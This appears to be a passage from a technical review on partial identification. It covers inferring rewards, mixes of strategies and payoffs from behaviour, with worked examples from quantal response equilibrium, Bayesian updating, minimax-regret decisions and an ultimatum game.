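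*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reliably recovered the attention habits of simulated agents, but left inferring rewards and attention together to future work. *More Than Irrational* (2025) is aimed at AI assistants, which could help a forgetful user better if they could infer what the user had forgotten. When people rate an AI system's answers, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) recommends adjusting the assumed rationality for each response. Discounting every rating in a situation where bias is likely would also discount the ratings of people who avoided the bias.

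### The same problem in games

Quantal response equilibrium has the same weakness as an unrestricted planner, because its random payoff disturbances can fit nearly any behaviour in a single game. Haile and colleagues show that this is still true if the disturbances must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. Requiring both conditions does restrict the behaviour that the theory can explain.

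Identical distributions aren't enough, as the earlier example shows, in which players choose an action 70% of the time although it is worse by a dollar. Suppose both disturbances are spread evenly between −$2 and $2. The disturbance for the worse action is $1.20 higher than the other, unless that would take it above $2, in which case it is $2.80 lower. It is higher 70% of the time, by enough to outweigh the dollar, so players choose the worse action exactly as often as in the data.

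If any payoffs can explain any behaviour, we can't infer unknown payoffs from behaviour in one game. In a laboratory, researchers know how much money is at stake, but players may also care about something else, such as fairness or, as with Clifton's ultimatum-game responder, their reputation.

Comparing games can make the theory testable. Suppose the disturbances have the same distribution in two games, but in the second game the expected payoff of action A is 2 higher, B's is 1 higher and C's is unchanged. Haile and colleagues prove that the share of players choosing A can't fall, and neither can the combined share choosing A or B. If the shares of A, B and C go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 45%, 40% and 15%, A's share has fallen, so either the theory is wrong or the distribution has changed. Researchers can also remove some of a player's options while keeping the opponents' behaviour fixed,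 and then apply Block and Marschak's test from the random utility model.

In reply to an earlier draft, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) proposed restricting players' responses directly. One restriction is that players must choose better actions more often than worse ones, which rules out the example with the dollar. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, describes a later version of the theory that predicts a set of possible behaviours without requiring a particular formula for the errors.

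These restrictions are not always realistic. Haile and colleagues note that larger payoffs might come with larger disturbances, and that some researchers who tested whether the same distribution could explain behaviour across treatments rejected that hypothesis.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Often we don't need the exact reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) count an ambiguity as harmless for a particular purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. We can use any of the three rewards in the table to predict the vendor's bookings under present conditions, but the choice matters when we predict what happens if the city changes the rules.

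Some ambiguities are harmless even when the rules change. For example, one vendor might gain 2 from each day in the square, while another gains 1 the evening before, on learning that they will be there the next day. With a discount factor of 0.5, 2 tomorrow is worth 1 tonight, so the two behave alike however the city allocates places. Changing the timing of rewards in this way is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

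Other ambiguities are harmless only until the environment changes. If the vendor has always got the place they booked, we have no evidence about how they would feel if they booked the square and the city sent them to the station. Any reward for this outcome would fit the data equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on what happens after an action, this freedom is enough to make the inferred reward arbitrary wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Even a small difference can be enough. A robot that learned a reward in a simulator could therefore behave badly in a real building where the floor is slightly more slippery.

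Asking people to compare outcomes can reveal more than watching them act, and it helps if they sometimes make mistakes. Under the logit model with λ = 1, someone who picks one sequence of events over another 73% of the time values it 1 more, and someone who picks it 88% of the time values it 2 more. Someone who never makes mistakes reveals only which sequence is better. This may not be enough to choose between a safe option and a gamble, because that choice depends on how much better the good outcomes are. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of all possible sequences, including short ones, determine the reward of everything that can happen. But this again depends on knowing exactly how people's mistakes relate to their preferences.

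## What can be concluded and decided when several mixes fit

When several mixes fit, an observer can still report all of them, make any prediction that follows from all of them, and choose actions that allow for the remaining uncertainty. Economists call the study of such cases partial identification.

### Reporting every mix that fits

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should report the whole identified set, because more precise conclusions often rest on assumptions they can't defend. In the wealth example, 65% of a population of cautious, moderate and bold agents are rich. An analyst who assumes that nobody is cautious concludes that half the population is bold, while one who assumes that nobody is moderate concludes that three quarters are bold. Manski calls such contradictory results "dueling certitudes". Both analysts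 have the same data, so neither can refute the other. Manski argues that researchers make such assumptions because scientists reward strong findings and the public wants clear recommendations.

An analyst who knows M can find the range of any share, or of any weighted sum of shares, by minimising and then maximising it over all mixes that satisfy p = Mπ, with no share negative. Both steps are linear programming problems, so the extremes lie at corners of the identified set, and standard software can find them even with thousands of strategies. *Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients* (Fang, Shaikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of home broadband with 16,807 types of customer, in which demand under new conditions is a weighted sum of the types' shares.

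With a limited sample, the analyst knows p only approximately. Fang and colleagues' method adds a proposed value of the prediction as an extra equation, then tests whether any mix could satisfy all the equations within sampling error. The values that pass the test form a confidence region for the prediction.

Bounds are harder to estimate when M also comes from data. Suppose two strategies each make people rich 65% of the time, and 65% of the population is rich. Any split between the two strategies fits. But if the analyst overestimates only the first probability, as 0.651, the only mix that fits has nobody following the first strategy. If the estimates are 0.651 and 0.652, no mix fits. *The Linear Programming Approach to Partially Identified Models* (Voronin, 2025) handles this by first letting the solution violate the conditions, with a penalty for doing so. This shows which conditions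 determine the bound, and the method then calculates the bound from those alone. *Inference for Linear Systems with Unknown Coefficients* (Bai, Tabord-Meehan and colleagues, 2026) develops a test of whether any solution exists when M is unknown.

### Predictions on which all the mixes agree

Suppose conditions change, so that cautious, moderate and bold agents now become rich with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Since the three shares sum to one, the fraction of rich people will be

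0.1c + 0.5m + 0.9b = 0.5 + 0.4(b − c)

The observer knows that b − c = 0.5, so every mix that fits predicts 70%.

If the probabilities become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 instead, the mixes predict different outcomes. A population that is half moderate and half bold will be 55% rich, and one that is a quarter cautious and three quarters bold will be 70% rich. The other mixes that fit give percentages between these two.

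The difference depends on the rows of M. Let a be the list of new probabilities, so that the prediction is aπ. If a is a weighted sum of the rows of M, we can write a = λM for some list of weights λ, and then

aπ = λMπ = λp

The right-hand side contains only the weights and the observed outcomes, so the observer can make the prediction without knowing the mix. In the first case,

(0.1, 0.5, 0.9) = 7/6 × (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) − 1/6 × (0.8, 0.5, 0.2)

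where the two lists on the right are the original chances of being rich and of not being rich. The prediction is therefore 7/6 of 65% minus 1/6 of 35%, which is 70%.

If a is not a weighted sum of the rows of M, some change h in the mix leaves the observed outcomes the same (Mh = 0) but alters the prediction (ah ≠ 0). If some mix that fits includes every strategy, a small change in the direction of h gives another mix that fits, so the observed outcomes don't determine the prediction. In the wealth example, h replaces two moderates with one cautious and one bold agent. In the observed setting, cautious, moderate and bold agents become rich with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so either pair produces one rich person on average. In the setting to be predicted, the moderates' probability is 0.2, so two moderates produce 0.4 rich people on average, while the other pair still produces 1. The predictions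 span 15 percentage points because the observer can't rule out swaps involving up to half the population.

The condition that some mix includes every strategy matters. If 80% of the original population had been rich, everyone would have to be bold, and the observer could make any prediction.

Some features of a population are also the same in every mix that fits. Epstein and Patel consider an observer who sees the distribution of people's beliefs but not the information they received. Some people may react too little to information and others too much. In their model, only the average bias affects how well a mix fits. So a population in which half the people react correctly and half fail to react 40% of the time fits exactly as well as one in which everyone fails to react 20% of the time. The data can sometimes show that people underreact on average, but not how the bias varies from person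 to person.

### What a Bayesian learns

Bayesian statisticians start with a probability for each possible mix and update it with data, so they can always give a single answer. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", a remark that San Martín and González call famous in *Bayesian identifiability* (2010). Poirier replied in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (1998) that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data leave beliefs about some quantities exactly as they were.

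By Bayes's rule, data change the odds between two mixes according to how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. Observationally equivalent mixes make all data equally probable, so their odds never change. The table gives an example with three possible mixes:

| Mix | Initial probability | After sampling 100 agents, 65 of them rich | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
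| Half moderate, half bold | 20% | 65% | 67% |
| One quarter cautious, three quarters bold | 10% | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone moderate | 70% | 2% | 0% |

The data almost eliminate the third mix, which predicts that only half the population is rich. The first two mixes become much more probable, but the odds between them stay at two to one. An observer who began with the opposite odds would also keep them, so the two observers would still disagree about these odds however much data they shared.

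Spreading the initial probability evenly doesn't solve the problem, because there is more than one way to do it. In the new conditions where the fraction of rich people could be anywhere from 55% to 70%, the average prediction is 62.5% if every cautious share from 0 to 0.25 is equally likely. The average is 64.2% if instead every proportion of cautious agents among those who aren't bold is equally likely. Both choices seem neutral, but data from the original conditions can't determine which to use.

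In *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* (2015), Baumeister and Hamilton conclude that researchers should use informative priors openly and defend them. They add in *Inference in Structural Vector Autoregressions* (2015) that the usual error bands for partially identified models have no formal justification unless there are reasons to think some parameter values more plausible than others. Informative priors make good sense if there is outside evidence, such as a survey of attitudes to risk showing that moderates are common.

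But such evidence rarely supplies a complete prior. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020), in *Uncertain Identification*, point out that researchers often have evidence about averages and spreads but choose the rest of the prior for convenience. They may also assume that two unknowns are unrelated when they don't know how the two are related. Giacomini and colleagues therefore use a single prior for what can be learned from the data and combine it with every possible prior over the explanations that fit the data equally well, which produces a range of answers.

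Their method can also include a theory that the analyst only partly believes. If, after seeing the data, an analyst gives a 50% probability to the theory that nobody is cautious, and otherwise allows any mix that fits, the average prediction lies between 55% and 62.5%. Giacomini and colleagues also calculate how strongly an analyst must believe an assumption to reach a given conclusion. In a standard model of the economy, an analyst can conclude that tighter monetary policy reduces output only if they give an initial probability of more than 5% to the assumption that prices don't react immediately.

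*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a prior only on the observable choice probabilities, not on equivalent explanations, and calculates the resulting probabilities for the identified set. If the set is probably empty, the model is probably misspecified.

### Can simplicity break the tie?

Another way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes two versions of it. One is that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Richard Swinburne defends this as a basic principle that needs no evidence. The other is that scientists should adopt simpler theories as working assumptions, which may be sensible just because they are easier to use. Elliott Sober rejects any general justification for preferring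 simplicity, and argues that it is a good guide only where background knowledge about the subject supports it.

Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and says defenders of Occam's razor have not shown that it leads to good decisions. The razor also gives no clear answer in the wealth example. If the simplest mix is the one with the fewest strategies, the two extreme mixes tie with two each, and their predictions differ the most. A preference for short descriptions can even favour the wrong answer, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued about planners and rewards.

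Bayesian reasoning gives some support to simplicity. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, a flexible theory spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it gives less to the one that occurs. Suppose one theory predicts that the fraction of rich people is equally likely to be anything from 60% to 70%, and another predicts the same for 20% to 80%. Finding that the fraction is 65% multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by six. But this advantage comes from making narrower predictions about what we observe, so it can't favour either of two mixes that both predict exactly 65%.

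### Choosing an offer in the ultimatum game

When several explanations fit the data equally well, acting on a prior over them can lead to bad decisions. Clifton's ultimatum game is an example. The responder considers any offer below 0.4 of the pot unfair. Accepting an unfair offer s is worth s − F, where F measures dislike of unfairness, and rejecting it is worth I, the expected gain from a reputation for toughness. Past games reveal only the sum F + I.

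The two candidates for (F, I) are again (0.15, 0.05), the fairness type, and (0.05, 0.15), the reputation type. In a final one-off game, where only F matters, an offer of 0.15 is enough for either type and leaves the proposer with 0.85. An offer of 0.05 leaves the proposer with 0.95 if the responder is the reputation type, but with nothing otherwise. (We assume that a responder who is indifferent accepts.)

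If the proposer gives the reputation type a probability of q, the low offer is worth 0.95q on average. It is better than the safe offer if

q > 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.895

Past games can't change q, so a proposer who starts with q = 0.9 will always make the low offer. The proposer expects to gain only 0.005 by taking this risk, since the low offer is worth 0.855 on average and the safe one 0.85. (Clifton's post swaps the words "Proposer" and "Responder" in places, but the equations make the roles clear.)

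Clifton worries that AI systems could misjudge one another in this way when they bargain. The post suggests choosing the systems' priors carefully and making sure they can reason about large numbers of models that fit equally well.

A proposer who doesn't trust any prior can look at the worst case instead. Manski compares two ways of doing this. The maximin rule chooses the action with the best worst outcome, which here is the safe offer. The minimax-regret rule looks at how much each action could lose compared with the best action for the true type. The low offer could lose 0.85 and the safe offer 0.10. Manski's formula balances these by making the low offer with probability

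0.10 / (0.85 + 0.10) ≈ 10.5%

The expected loss is then about 0.09 whichever type the responder is, slightly less than the 0.10 that the safe offer could lose.

| Approach | Proposer's average payoff from fairness type | Proposer's average payoff from reputation type |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging with q = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Averaging with q = 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Maximin | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Minimax regret | 0.76 | 0.86 |
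| Knowing the type | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Here, minimax regret loses 0.09 against the fairness type and gains 0.01 against the reputation type, which seems a poor trade unless the reputation type is very likely. A proposer who averages over the types never needs to randomise. Randomising is easier to defend when a decision covers many people, because a policymaker can give different treatments to different groups.

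Past games are useful even though they can't separate the types. Suppose the proposer had no candidates in mind and knew only that F and I aren't negative. Without past games, only an offer of 0.4 would be certain to succeed, leaving the proposer with 0.6. If the proposer also knows from past games that F + I = 0.2, then F can't be more than 0.2, so an offer of 0.2 is certain to succeed and leaves the proposer with 0.8.

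Real decisions usually involve sampling error as well. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, consider a policymaker who estimates a policy's effect with standard error σ, when the true effect may differ by up to k from the one the data can reveal. If k is less than about 1.25σ, the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive, as if k were zero. If k is larger, the rule is to randomise when the estimate is close to zero.

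They apply this to the decision whether to raise the ability score that students need for a Colombian college subsidy. The data show how the subsidy affects students at the present threshold, but it may affect those with higher scores differently. The estimated effect of raising the threshold is a loss of about $6,400 per affected student. In five of the nine versions they calculate, the rule is to leave the threshold unchanged. Under the weakest assumptions, the effect could be anything from a loss of $18,600 to a gain of $5,900, and the rule is to raise the threshold with a probability of 24%. Qiu and Stoye acknowledge that recommending randomisation may be controversial.

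### Paying for a distinguishing experiment

Before choosing an offer, the proposer could pay for an experiment to learn the responder's type. Watching more repeated games would not help, but offering 0.10 in an anonymous one-off game would, because only the reputation type would accept it.

If the proposer knew the type, the average payoff would be 0.95q + 0.85(1 − q), or 0.85 + 0.10q. Subtracting the payoff from the best offer without the experiment gives the most that the proposer should pay:

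| Probability of reputation type (q) | Best offer without experiment | Average payoff without experiment | Value of experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 89.5% | Either | 0.85 | 0.089 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.085 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.941 | 0.009 |

The experiment is worth most to a proposer who is undecided between the two offers. Someone who is 99% sure of the reputation type would pay very little for it, even though it would save them 0.85 if they were wrong. An overconfident proposer therefore makes a risky offer and skips the experiment that could correct their belief.

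The proposer can also experiment by making the low offer in a real game. Suppose the proposer will play one-off games with n responders who are all of the same type and don't hear about each other's games. The first response to a low offer reveals the type, and the proposer can use this knowledge in the other games. Starting with a low offer is worthwhile if

q > 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.10n)

This threshold is 89.5% for a single game, 81% for two games and 46% for ten.

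### Responders who hide their type

These calculations assume that responders don't try to mislead the proposer. Clifton points out that agents sometimes deliberately hide their type. In a pooling equilibrium, for example, different types choose the same action, and none of them could do better by acting differently.

For example, suppose the proposer offers 0.10 as a test, and the responder knows that they will play one more game with the same pot. If a reputation type accepts, they gain 0.05 after subtracting 0.05 for their dislike of unfairness, but they reveal their type. The proposer then offers 0.05 in the last game, which is worth nothing to them after the same subtraction. If they reject the test offer, they gain nothing at first but may then get the safe offer of 0.15, which is worth 0.10 to them. So they reject it, as a fairness type would, and the proposer learns nothing.

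Changing the test offer doesn't help. A reputation type would still reject anything below 0.15, because accepting it is worth less than 0.10 to that type, and both types would accept anything higher. This pooling works only if q is below 0.895. If q were higher, the proposer would make the low offer even after an uninformative rejection, so a reputation type would gain nothing by always hiding.

Repeating the test with other responders in the same position would give the same result. To separate the types, the proposer has to change the responders' incentives so that they lose more by hiding their type than they gain, for instance by keeping the last game secret or using a much larger pot in the test. The observer also can't treat M as fixed when people know how others will use the data. Responders who accept 0.10 in an anonymous experiment might reject it once they know future proposers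 will see their record.
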